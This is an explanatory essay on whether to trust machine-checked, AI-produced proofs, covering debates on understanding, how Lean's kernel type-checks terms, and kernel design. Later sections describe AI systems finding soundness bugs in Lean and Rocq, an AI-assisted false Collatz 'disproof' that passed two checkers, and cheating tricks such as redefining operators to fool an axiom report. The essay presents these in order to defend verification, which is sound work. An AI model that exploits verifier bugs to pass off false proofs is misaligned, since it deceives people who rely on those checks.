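In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs," De Millo, Lipton and Perlis describe a proof as a message. A mathematician explains a new proof to friends at a blackboard, and reconsiders it if they are unconvinced. If they find it believable, the mathematician circulates a draft. Referees read it next, and then a wider audience does. Readers who accept the proof restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other work, which increases confidence in the theorem. For instance, Paul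 Cohen's technique of forcing was so radical in 1964 that hardly anyone understood the proof that used it. Other people then connected forcing with more familiar ideas in algebra and logic, and by 1979 graduate students in set theory were learning it routinely.

Formal verifications don't go through any of this, because nobody wants to read them. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer can believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

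One example that De Millo and colleagues give weakens their case. An American and a Japanese group of topologists had announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake, though both badly wanted to. A third group then produced a proof that agreed with the Americans. De Millo and colleagues conclude that a proof does little by itself to make a theorem believable. But both of the original proofs involved complex calculations, which computers check much better than people do. A proof assistant would probably have located the error.

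They also thought that fully automatic verification was out of the question, partly because formal proofs would be immensely long. Length has been less of an obstacle than they expected, as the 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem show. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, says it made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He complains that it offered a choice between ignoring verification and accepting an unrealistic version of it that only naive supporters wanted.

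In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue that De Millo and colleagues were wrong to call mechanical checking futile but right that a proof nobody reads confers no belief. The second claim is now doubtful as a description of how people behave, since many people believe Lean-checked proofs that nobody has read, but that doesn't settle whether they should.

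### Understanding as the product

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argues that mathematicians find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics, and that theorems are only part of this work. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, the result was controversial. Thurston thinks few people seriously doubted it, and that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

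Thurston's example of understanding is the derivative, a basic idea in calculus. It can be thought of as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or the view of a curve under an ever stronger microscope. Thurston remembers learning each of these as something new. He warns that the differences between them start to disappear when they are translated into precise formal definitions, unless the translator takes great care.

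Thurston had also seen what can happen when mathematicians prove theorems faster than others can understand them. Early in his career he proved major results about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published them in a style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it, although many interesting questions remained open. Thurston blames the difficulty of his papers and the shortage of theorems left for others to get credit for. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people and put much more effort into explaining his ideas.

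Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized speculative mathematics, using Thurston's work as an example, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that his essay defended the integrity of that work. People who quote the essay against proof assistants often leave out this context. Thurston called the effort to formalize mathematics by computer "very worthwhile" and expected mathematicians to be using such software before long.

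### The argument applied to AI proofs

Friedman, whose essay in Proofs and Prompts describes Lean as a mechanized sceptic, makes the point about authority most directly. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider that he knows OpenAI's October results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. This is Descartes's method of accepting only what one is entirely convinced of. Descartes saw that it was too strict for most everyday matters, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can follow it because the things they study are abstract.

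Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. Someone who doubts this can try to picture a line that crosses at three, and failing will convince them. A person who had only seen Lean accept the same fact would miss that experience. Friedman thinks years of such attempts build the intuition that experts rely on. He once described a problem to a famous mathematician, who in a single conversation picked out conditions that had taken Friedman and his advisor several months to find.

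Nesterov questions how certain proofs ever were. Mathematicians adopted Hilbert's formal definition of proof and could then boast that their subject, unlike the natural sciences, did not depend on trusting other people's work. Nesterov calls this "a convenient lie", because nobody wrote proofs that way. He also compares proofs with programs, which people usually accept if they run correctly. People happily use neural networks that beat chess grandmasters or tell cats from dogs, although nobody can explain how the networks do it. Treating proofs the same way would change mathematicians' practice, even though the formal definition has been in place for a century.

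In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy worked well when people solved the problems, because anyone who settled a famous question had usually understood something new. An AI system can settle one without any person learning why the answer is true. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), Michael Harris, a co-author of another declaration by mathematicians, also describes expanding human understanding as the primary goal of mathematics.

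DeMillo and Lipton (2026), who wrote the 1979 paper with a third colleague, go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". They write that a Lean check conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. They challenge AI developers to submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and to send someone who can explain it and answer questions. That would be a good test of whether anyone understands the result, but a weaker test of its truth.

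DeMillo and Lipton also list the AI model's own reasoning among the things a person must trust before accepting a Lean-checked proof. This is a mistake, because Lean's kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how the model produced it. Near the end, they accept that Lean checks and human examination both offer grounds for rational inference, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that an unreadable proof is no proof.

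These writers tend to combine three claims: that understanding is valuable, that knowledge requires it, and that it makes errors less likely. A person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

### Is understanding valuable?

Hardly anyone denies that human understanding of mathematics is valuable. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, observes that philosophers of mathematics have mostly studied how to justify claims to knowledge, although people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding. Understanding also has practical value. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind all of them could do many new things. He adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central only for people who would not also let AI do the understanding and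 applying.

An unexplained solution can also discourage people from looking for an explanation. Bessis recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that he announced his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote up the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would write it up, but now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive. Much the same happened in the study of foliations, and AI systems could have this effect on hundreds of problems at once.

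The case for human understanding is not a reason to doubt a checked theorem. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes Tao's thought experiment about a cancer treatment produced by AI. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asks how comfortable people would be taking it. His critics answer that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it. That patient could still want researchers to find out why it works.

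### Does knowledge require understanding?

sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, replies that the purpose of a system like Lean is to separate a theorem's validity from anyone's understanding of it. The post answers a joke that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too long for anyone to check, when in fact anyone can check it by running Lean.

Mathematicians also rely constantly on theorems whose proofs they have not read. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), arguing that good reasons to think someone else has good evidence for a claim can be good reasons to believe it. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment alone. If knowing a result required having all the evidence oneself, none of the 99 would know what they had discovered.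 Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group.

A mathematical example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the algebraic structures used to describe symmetry. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers by about a hundred authors. Many mathematicians use the result, but few have read more than a small part of the proof, so by Friedman's standard almost none of them know that it is true.

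Friedman's side can answer that these mathematicians are relying on people who have read the proof. As a graduate student, Thurston was suspicious when people cited papers they had not read. He then found that he could ask about any doubtful result, and somebody would explain it or send him to a person or text that could. A kernel can only accept the proof again, not explain it.

The difference is real, but it matters more for explaining why a theorem is true than for justifying belief in it. Trusting expert readers can also go wrong. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one large case was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap only in 2004, with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. Until then, anyone who cited the theorem because experts had read the whole proof was mistaken, since there was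 no complete proof to read.

If knowledge depended on a living reader, people could also stop knowing a theorem while its proof was still in the library. Thurston thought that by the 1990s few mathematicians understood foliations as well as researchers had in the 1970s, but it would be strange to conclude that people no longer knew his theorems.

People can repeat a Lean check, but they have to trust an expert's honesty and memory. Calling both kinds of trust an appeal to authority hides this difference, which favours Lean. Most people would also say that someone who multiplies 83 by 97 on a calculator knows the answer.

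A weaker version of the claim is harder to reject. Knowing a theorem seems to require understanding its statement, even if it doesn't require understanding the proof. The person with the calculator knows what multiplication is, but someone who runs Lean on a theorem about objects they have never heard of learns that some statement is true and hardly knows the theorem.

### Does understanding prevent errors?

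Thurston argues that reliable theorems come mainly from careful and critical thinking about ideas, because people are usually poor at checking formal correctness but quite good at spotting possible weaknesses. His example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Experts quickly came to believe that it was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details.

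Thurston submitted his essay in October 1993. Within weeks, Wiles acknowledged a serious gap in his proof, and he and Richard Taylor did not get around it until the following autumn. The experts had been right about the ideas, but the proof was incomplete. Jaffe and Quinn raised another objection in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994). They wrote that Thurston was a mathematician of extraordinary power and should be careful about assuming that informal methods that satisfied him would meet other people's needs.

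A convincing explanation can also be wrong. De Millo and colleagues mention Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Presumably many readers felt they understood the proof during that time.

Understanding is more useful against errors that a kernel can't detect. Kallel and El Louadi point out that a person who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so also checks that the statement makes sense. Machine checking removes the need for that reading, so this check on the statement can be lost.

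Proponents of relying on human understanding compare two OpenAI results from 2026. In May, a model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves, and the result entered the literature within weeks. In August, OpenAI released a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups, with a complete Lean proof. A critic said that the groups in the counterexample did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions, and others disputed the criticism. Four weeks later, no qualified specialist had publicly settled what the formal statement meant, and some people were asking language models which side was right.

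Two results in different fields are too few to show how often this happens, and a specialist could have settled the Connes dispute without understanding the whole proof. But the May result shows what understanding can add. The five mathematicians traced its crucial ideas to earlier work, and one of them, Will Sawin, later supplied an explicit constant that the original argument lacked.

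## How a small proof kernel works

The case for trusting machine checks depends on the kernel. Lean's kernel works by *type checking*, which many programming languages also use to catch mistakes. A *type* describes what kind of thing an expression is. The number 3 has type `Nat`, and a function that doubles natural numbers has type `Nat → Nat`, so a type checker can reject an attempt to double a word.

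In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves leads to a contradiction, because it is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. He introduced types into logic in 1903. Hales explains that type theory makes any such definition a syntax error.

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression, or *term*, of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, the kernel computes the term's type and compares it with the statement.

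### One proof, checked by hand

Here is a Lean proof that "A and B" implies "B and A".

```
theorem and_swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The symbol `∧` means "and", and `h` is the assumed proof of A ∧ B. `And.right` takes the proof of B out of `h`, `And.left` takes out the proof of A, and `And.intro` combines them into a proof of B ∧ A.

Before the kernel checks this, another part of Lean, the *elaborator*, fills in what the author left out. The result is a function that takes two propositions, A and B, and a proof of A ∧ B. The `@` signs show that every argument is now written out.

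```
fun (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) =>
  @And.intro B A (@And.right A B h) (@And.left A B h)
```

The kernel already has the types of the three library functions on record:

- `And.left` turns a proof of a ∧ b into a proof of a, for any propositions a and b.
- `And.right` turns a proof of a ∧ b into a proof of b.
- `And.intro` takes a proof of a and then a proof of b, and returns a proof of a ∧ b.

It then works outwards from the smallest parts of the term. The table leaves out the `@` signs.

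| Part of the term | Its type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | A ∧ B | The start of the function gives this type |
| `And.right A B` | A ∧ B → B | A and B replace a and b in the recorded type |
| `And.right A B h` | B | The function needs a proof of A ∧ B, and `h` is one |
| `And.left A B h` | A | The same reasoning applies to `And.left` |
| `And.intro B A` | B → A → B ∧ A | B replaces a, and A replaces b |
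| `And.intro B A (And.right A B h)` | A → B ∧ A | The function needs a proof of B and gets one |
| `And.intro B A (And.right A B h) (And.left A B h)` | B ∧ A | The function needs a proof of A and gets one |
| The whole function | For all A and B, A ∧ B → B ∧ A | It takes A, B and `h`, and returns a proof of B ∧ A |

The last type is the statement of the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof and records `and_swap` for later proofs to use.

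Suppose the author forgets to swap the two halves and writes `And.intro B A (And.left A B h) (And.right A B h)`. `And.intro B A` must be applied to a proof of B, but `And.left A B h` has type A. A and B are different variables, so the kernel reports an error. Or suppose the author returns `h`. The resulting function is valid, but its type is A ∧ B → A ∧ B. The kernel rejects it at the final comparison because it proves a different theorem.

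*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, gives a rule for each of the few kinds of expression. To prove things about Lean, *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reduces the language to six kinds: variables, references to earlier declarations, function applications, function definitions, "for all" statements, and universes, which are types of types such as `Prop`. The proof of `and_swap` and its type use all six.

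The kernel counts the two types as equal if they are written identically or become identical after it unfolds definitions and carries out computations. In the earlier proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the term's type was "there exists a number `half` with a + b = 2 × `half`", but the theorem was stated as `IsEven (a + b)`. These match only after the kernel unfolds `IsEven`. Similarly, the kernel accepts a proof of 4 = 4 as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. Which definitions it unfolds, and in what order, greatly affects its speed, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that a naive strategy is likely to be unacceptably slow.

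A kernel also has to check new types. An author defines the natural numbers, for example, by listing two ways to make one: zero, and the successor of a number already made. Lean provides a matching principle of induction. Some self-referential definitions would let someone prove a contradiction, so the kernel restricts how a new type may refer to itself. These rules for *inductive types* are among the most complicated in the kernel.

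For axioms, the kernel checks only that the statement is well formed. An author can declare 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom, and the kernel will accept it and everything that follows from it.

### Separating the search from the check

People rarely write proof terms by hand. Tactics such as `rw` build them, and an AI system usually writes tactics. None of this has to be trusted, because a fault in it can't admit a false theorem unless the kernel also has a fault or an axiom is false.

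Tool developers have a good deal of freedom because the kernel checks the proofs their tools produce. Aesop, a Lean library that searches for proofs automatically, uses a type definition that breaks the kernel's rules. Aesop's code marks the definition as unsafe, which bars it from appearing in any proof. Users can still rely on the proofs Aesop finds, because those are ordinary terms that the kernel checks.

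Rocq has the same division. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) explains that Rocq's tactics build a term that would be possible but tedious to write by hand, and that the kernel then type-checks this term.

The elaborator translates the theorem statement as well as the proof, so a fault in the elaborator could give the kernel a different statement from the one the author intended. The kernel would then correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

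### The de Bruijn criterion

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built his Automath system on this separation in the late 1960s. *A Verifying Program for AUTOMATH* (Zandleven, 1973) describes its checker's procedures for substitution, reduction and definitional equality, the same operations that Lean's kernel uses. Automath's logic is also related to Lean's. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) presents a general version of Automath using a system that adds definitions to the Calculus of Constructions. Lean and Rocq extend that calculus with inductive types.

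Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, say that a proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it offers "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". The proof may take up several megabytes, but the checker can still be small because it only has to confirm that each step follows one of a few logical rules.

A system can therefore fall short if it keeps no complete proof to hand over, or if its rules are too complicated for anyone to write a small checker for them. The main rival design does not store the proof, and its supporters say that the rules of systems with stored proofs have grown too complicated.

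### Milner's design: only the kernel can make a theorem

In 1972, Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored whole proofs and kept filling up the memory of a computer that could address little more than one megabyte. Lawrence Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recounts how Milner solved this in the next version, Edinburgh LCF. The system carried out each step of a proof but stored only the resulting theorem, much as a lecturer erases earlier steps from a small blackboard to make room.

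To make this safe, Milner gave theorems a protected type in the programming language. Any program can hold a theorem or pass it around, but only the kernel's functions can create one, and each of those functions applies a valid rule of inference. HOL Light and Isabelle still work this way. In HOL Light, the proof of "B and A" from "A and B" looks like this:

```
let th = ASSUME `A /\ B` in
CONJ (CONJUNCT2 th) (CONJUNCT1 th);;
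```

The kernel rule `ASSUME` creates the theorem that A ∧ B follows from A ∧ B. `CONJUNCT2` derives B from this theorem, `CONJUNCT1` derives A, and `CONJ` combines them into the theorem that B ∧ A follows from A ∧ B. These three functions are outside the kernel, since HOL Light defines "and" in terms of equality, but they can create theorems only by calling the kernel's rules. The final theorem includes no record of how the program reached it. A programmer who forgets to swap the halves gets the theorem that A ∧ B follows from A ∧ B, which is also true.

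Lean, Rocq and Metamath store proofs, so a sceptic can run a separate checker on the finished proof. With HOL Light, they would normally have to rerun the whole proof-building program, relying on the same kernel and on the programming language to protect the theorem type.

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison argues that a system of Milner's kind meets the de Bruijn criterion in a sense, because the kernel checks every step as it is made. Paulson, a leading developer of Isabelle, treats the two designs as alternatives. The disagreement is partly about words, but if nobody saved the steps, someone who doubts the theorem a year later can only rerun the program. People can modify such a kernel to record the steps, as Steven Obua did for HOL Light so that Isabelle could check its proofs.

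### How small the kernels are

HOL Light has the smaller kernel by far. Harrison puts it at about 400 lines of code, with ten rules of inference. The system adds three mathematical axioms, one of which states that an infinite set exists.

Figures for Lean are less exact. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) wrote that he had told people for years that Lean had a small core, but did not know its size. Floris van Doorn replied that he guessed the official kernel was about 20,000 lines. He put two independent checkers, lean4lean and nanoda, at 6,000 to 8,000 lines each, including code for displaying results. On these figures, a Lean checker is roughly 15 to 50 times as long as HOL Light's kernel. The ratio is only a rough guide to complexity, since much of a Lean checker's code is there to make it fast enough for Mathlib.

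Lean clearly allows independent checking, since other people can write checkers for it. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, listed 36 entries in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX, though some are variants of one another and several can't yet handle Mathlib. Whether 6,000 lines of code is small depends on who has to read them. A determined programmer could, but most mathematicians would have to take somebody's word that the code is right.

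### Paulson's objection and de Moura's defence

In July 2026, someone published a false disproof of a famous conjecture, which both Lean's kernel and nanoda had accepted as valid. A few days later, in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argued that storing proofs had made systems less reliable. He compares it to "driving everywhere pulling a spare car on a trailer", only for the car to break down from the trailer's weight and the spare not to work either.

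Paulson uses "the weight of the trailer" to mean everything that systems such as Lean and Rocq put in the kernel. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, and Rocq's also handles recursive functions. In set theory or the simpler type theory behind HOL Light, people construct these from a few basic principles. For example, they define a recursive data type as the smallest set closed under certain operations, then prove that it behaves as it should. This is tedious, but a mistake can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Paulson borrows Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of "theft over honest toil". He recommends HOL Light or a related system, HOL4, to anyone concerned mainly with soundness, and concedes that Isabelle has had more bugs than either.

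Lean's history supports much of this. Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, explains that Lean's designers wanted a smaller kernel than Rocq's because they had seen reports of bugs in Rocq. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4 added large-number arithmetic, a more complicated kind of inductive type and other features to improve performance, and these additions introduced some soundness bugs.

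But storing proofs doesn't require a large kernel. Metamath stores every step of every proof, and its checkers need little more than a rule for substituting one expression for another. Lean's kernel also omits some of what Paulson objects to. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that code outside the kernel translates recursive functions into the basic induction principles, whereas Rocq's kernel contains a termination checker that users have to trust. Paulson's criticism therefore applies mainly to the type theory that Lean and Rocq share. He says he isn't sure why that theory can't build such things from a more basic one.

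Proofs take space to store and time to check, but the amounts are manageable. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, the exported version of Mathlib takes up 5.9 gigabytes. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time and ten gigabytes of memory to check it, and the fastest entry needs about a minute. In everyday use, Lean avoids much of this burden because importing a library theorem usually doesn't load its proof.

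Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura (2026) defended proof terms in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Only code that sent a definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug, because the elaborator would have caught the fault. Some people proposed forbidding such code. De Moura replied that safety can't depend on an untrusted part of the system to block bad terms, since an attacker could bypass the elaborator anyway by writing Lean's compiled files directly or changing the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad terms by itself, in its own process, and de Moura counts this isolation among the main advantages of proof terms.

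Milner's design usually lacks that isolation. The kernel runs in the same program as the code that searches for proofs, so code that broke the language's protections or altered memory could forge a theorem. In his 2022 essay, Paulson considers a contractor who cuts corners in a verified operating system and hides it. He allows that defending against such people would take security engineering, but says this "smacks of paranoia" to him. He may well be right about mathematicians who check their own work, but when a proof comes from an AI system that nobody trusts, Lean's developers treat its author as a possible attacker. A finished file that can be moved to another machine is then very useful.

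Paulson also writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura reports that an AI system later found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. People were deliberately looking for those mistakes, so Paulson's statement may still hold for ordinary use, but the mistakes show that a second checker can catch what the main kernel misses.

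The best design for untrusted proofs would combine a kernel as small as HOL Light's with a stored proof that anyone can check. But mathematicians have built Mathlib on Lean's richer type theory, and moving the library would be an enormous job.

### What else people have to trust

A correct kernel can still give a misleading result if something around it fails. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists what users rely on besides the kernel's own code, and the main items are these:

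| Part of the trusted base | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and axioms | A false axiom lets an author prove anything | An axiom report, or a fixed list of permitted axioms |
| The checker's compiler and runtime | They turn a correct kernel into a faulty program | Checkers written in different languages |
| Large-number arithmetic | The kernel accepts a wrong calculation | Checkers that use different arithmetic libraries |
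| Operating system and hardware | A memory error or tampering changes the result | Repeating the check on other machines |
| Display | Changed notation or look-alike characters hide what the theorem says | Comparison with a trusted statement |

Some of these risks are remote. Harrison notes that computers are mechanically infallible for most practical purposes, though he has no fully satisfactory answer for a sceptic who doubts the compiler, the operating system and the hardware all at once. A more ordinary risk is that Rocq has options that switch off some of the kernel's checks, so anyone told that Rocq accepted a proof should also find out which options the author used.

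An axiom report covers the top row of the table. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof depends on, and for `and_swap` the list is empty. The list also shows whether a proof relies on Lean's compiler. To speed up a long calculation, an author can have Lean compile and run a program, then accept the output as an axiom. According to Lean's reference manual, these axioms have `_native` in their names. Independent checkers can't repeat the calculation because they don't have access to Lean's compiler.

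The report comes from the same Lean session that ran the untrusted file, so code in that file could undermine the report by adding a theorem to the session's records without sending it to the kernel, or by changing how Lean reads the theorem line. The tool `lean4checker` catches some of these tricks by running the stored proofs through the kernel again, but it doesn't check that the stored files are in a valid format, and an attacker could corrupt them.

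Comparator closes most of the remaining gaps. For example, someone could cheat by submitting a version of `and_swap` that first redefines `∧` so that `B ∧ A` just means "true". The theorem line would look the same, the kernel would accept a one-word proof, and the axiom report would be clean. Comparator would reject the submission because its definition of `∧` doesn't match the one behind the user's trusted statement.

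Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof as plain data, and only then checks that data outside the sandbox, where the submission's code can no longer run. Users still have to rely on comparator itself, so Rute (2025), in a proposal for a tool of this kind, argued that developers should treat any failure in such a tool as seriously as a kernel bug.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

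The kernel is a short program, so one can try to prove it correct, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits how far this can go. A consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be no reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

Harrison distinguishes between proving that HOL Light's logic is sound and proving that its code follows that logic. Gödel's theorem means that a proof of the logic's consistency has to use another logic that is stronger in some respect, but it doesn't rule out a proof that the code follows the rules.

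Harrison therefore proved two closely related results. He proved that ordinary HOL Light is consistent, using HOL Light with an extra axiom that provides a larger infinite set, and in ordinary HOL Light he proved the consistency of a version without the axiom that an infinite set exists. The result about the weaker version is still useful because almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had come from renaming variables incorrectly, and such bugs lead to contradictions with or without infinite sets. A proof about the weaker version would therefore expose most of them. Both proofs covered a detailed model of the kernel, but not its rules for introducing definitions.

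Work on the other systems has needed similar assumptions. Carneiro had earlier shown that Lean is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when any finite number of extremely large sets are added to it. That proof doesn't directly cover the features Lean 4 added. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) describes a verified checker for most of Rocq's core language and takes as an axiom that every computation on a well-typed term eventually stops. Users of that checker don't have to trust the kernel's code, but they still have to trust the typing rules and this axiom. The same limit applies to the proof that Claude's kernel for Lean is consistent.

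A proof assistant's proof of its own correctness also risks being circular, since the assistant might accept it only because of a bug. Harrison replies that a bug nobody has noticed elsewhere is unlikely to affect just this proof, and that Isabelle, which has a quite different internal design, can check the proof too. The first reply assumes that bugs affect proofs by accident. It is much weaker when the proof was written by an AI system that can find and exploit a bug, so most of the reassurance about AI-written correctness proofs has to come from checking them with a separate program.

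## Errors found in proof kernels and what a second kernel adds

Proof kernels have bugs, like other programs. The most serious kind is a *soundness bug*, which lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. Because anything follows from a contradiction, someone who can get a kernel to accept one contradiction can get it to accept any statement.

For years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. Joachim Breitner, who works at the organization that develops Lean (the Lean FRO), recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Carneiro, who wrote the checker lean4lean, had already explained that ordinary testing misses such bugs because they tend to be in places where developers hadn't imagined an error and so never tested. An AI system searching for contradictions isn't limited to the errors developers imagined.

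### The bugs of early 2026 and July

Earlier in the year, a researcher working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Rocq had had soundness bugs before, and Paulson blames several of them on how the kernel handles recursive functions.

In July, Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Lean's kernel skipped a check on one kind of definition that it applied to others. The Lean FRO fixed the bug in a July 22 release. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. Such an attacker already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator checks proofs in a separate process, so the bug did not affect its users.

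Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

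Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. This bug was worse than Hulin's because the false proof still worked after export to another process. The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that an attacker could exploit it even against people who used comparator.

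### Why two checkers accepted the same false proof

The proof exploited two unrelated faults, one in each checker. Lean's fault was in how it handled *nested inductive types*, whose members can contain lists or other collections of members of the same type. In a family tree, for example, each person has a list of children, and each child is the root of a smaller tree. To check such a definition, the kernel first translates it into a simpler form. The translation could drop parts of the definition before the kernel had checked them.

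Nanoda did check those parts, but the copy that accepted the proof was missing a check on a different kind of expression. The proof contained an expression that this copy wrongly accepted, in a place that Lean's kernel never inspected.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof. De Moura writes that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find this kind of bug. If the model had seen the report, its proof exploited a known bug in copies of nanoda that had not yet been updated. Either way, de Moura advises keeping both checkers up to date.

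Lean4lean had the same fault as Lean's official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of that kernel's code and lacked the same check. *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's page on Lean's package index, Reservoir, warns that lean4lean probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation".

Carneiro's choice to follow the official kernel closely also has advantages. Lean4lean inherits the official kernel's faster algorithms, and a proof that lean4lean is correct would provide a good deal of information about the official kernel. Carneiro has been working on that proof for years. In July it did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura thinks completing that part would have exposed the bug.

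### What nanoda caught

Paulson said on July 30 that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported the mistakes in Lean's kernel that nanoda caught. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had found them with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity.

De Moura's report links to six fixes. The Lean FRO's August 10 release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), classify the underlying errors by how much harm they could have done.

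| Classification | Fixes | Affected comparator users who ran only the official kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness bug | 3 | 1 of the 3 |
| Possible soundness bug | 1 | No |
| Not known to affect soundness | 2 | Not applicable |

Nanoda guarded against at least three soundness bugs in the official kernel. One was serious because a false proof exploiting it would have passed comparator unless the user had also turned on a second checker.

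These catches weaken Paulson's comparison of stored proofs to a spare car that doesn't work. The lack of earlier catches was never strong evidence for that comparison, because kernel bugs rarely affect a proof by accident and independent checkers had few chances to catch one.

Checkers can also disagree harmlessly. In January, James Hanson and Joachim Breitner discussed a Lean Kernel Arena test in which Nanoda had accepted a file that labelled something as a theorem although it was not a proposition. The official kernel and lean4lean enforce the rule against this. Breitner called the case borderline because nobody could use it to prove a contradiction. Someone has to work out what each disagreement means, but they at least know where to look.

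The search for bugs continued through August, and de Moura published a second postmortem on the 24th. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the Lean FRO's notes to the September 14 release, reports three soundness issues found through AI adversarial testing, though some may be bugs that earlier releases had already patched. Lean's developers also added defensive checks throughout the kernel. The public comparator website now runs nanoda by default, and its maintainers track new nanoda versions daily.

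### How much a second checker reduces the risk

A second checker helps most when it fails on different proofs from the first. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that each of two checkers accepts one in every 1,000 flawed proofs, and that the flaws are accidental.

If the checkers' faults are independent, the chance that both accept a given flawed proof is

> 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

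Now suppose that half of each checker's wrong acceptances come from code they share. Then one flawed proof in 2,000 passes both because of a shared fault. Only about one in four million gets past both through separate faults, so the total is still about one in 2,000, and the second checker has only halved the risk. Even if the checkers shared just a tenth of their wrong acceptances, about one flawed proof in 10,000 would pass both, a hundred times as many as with independent faults.

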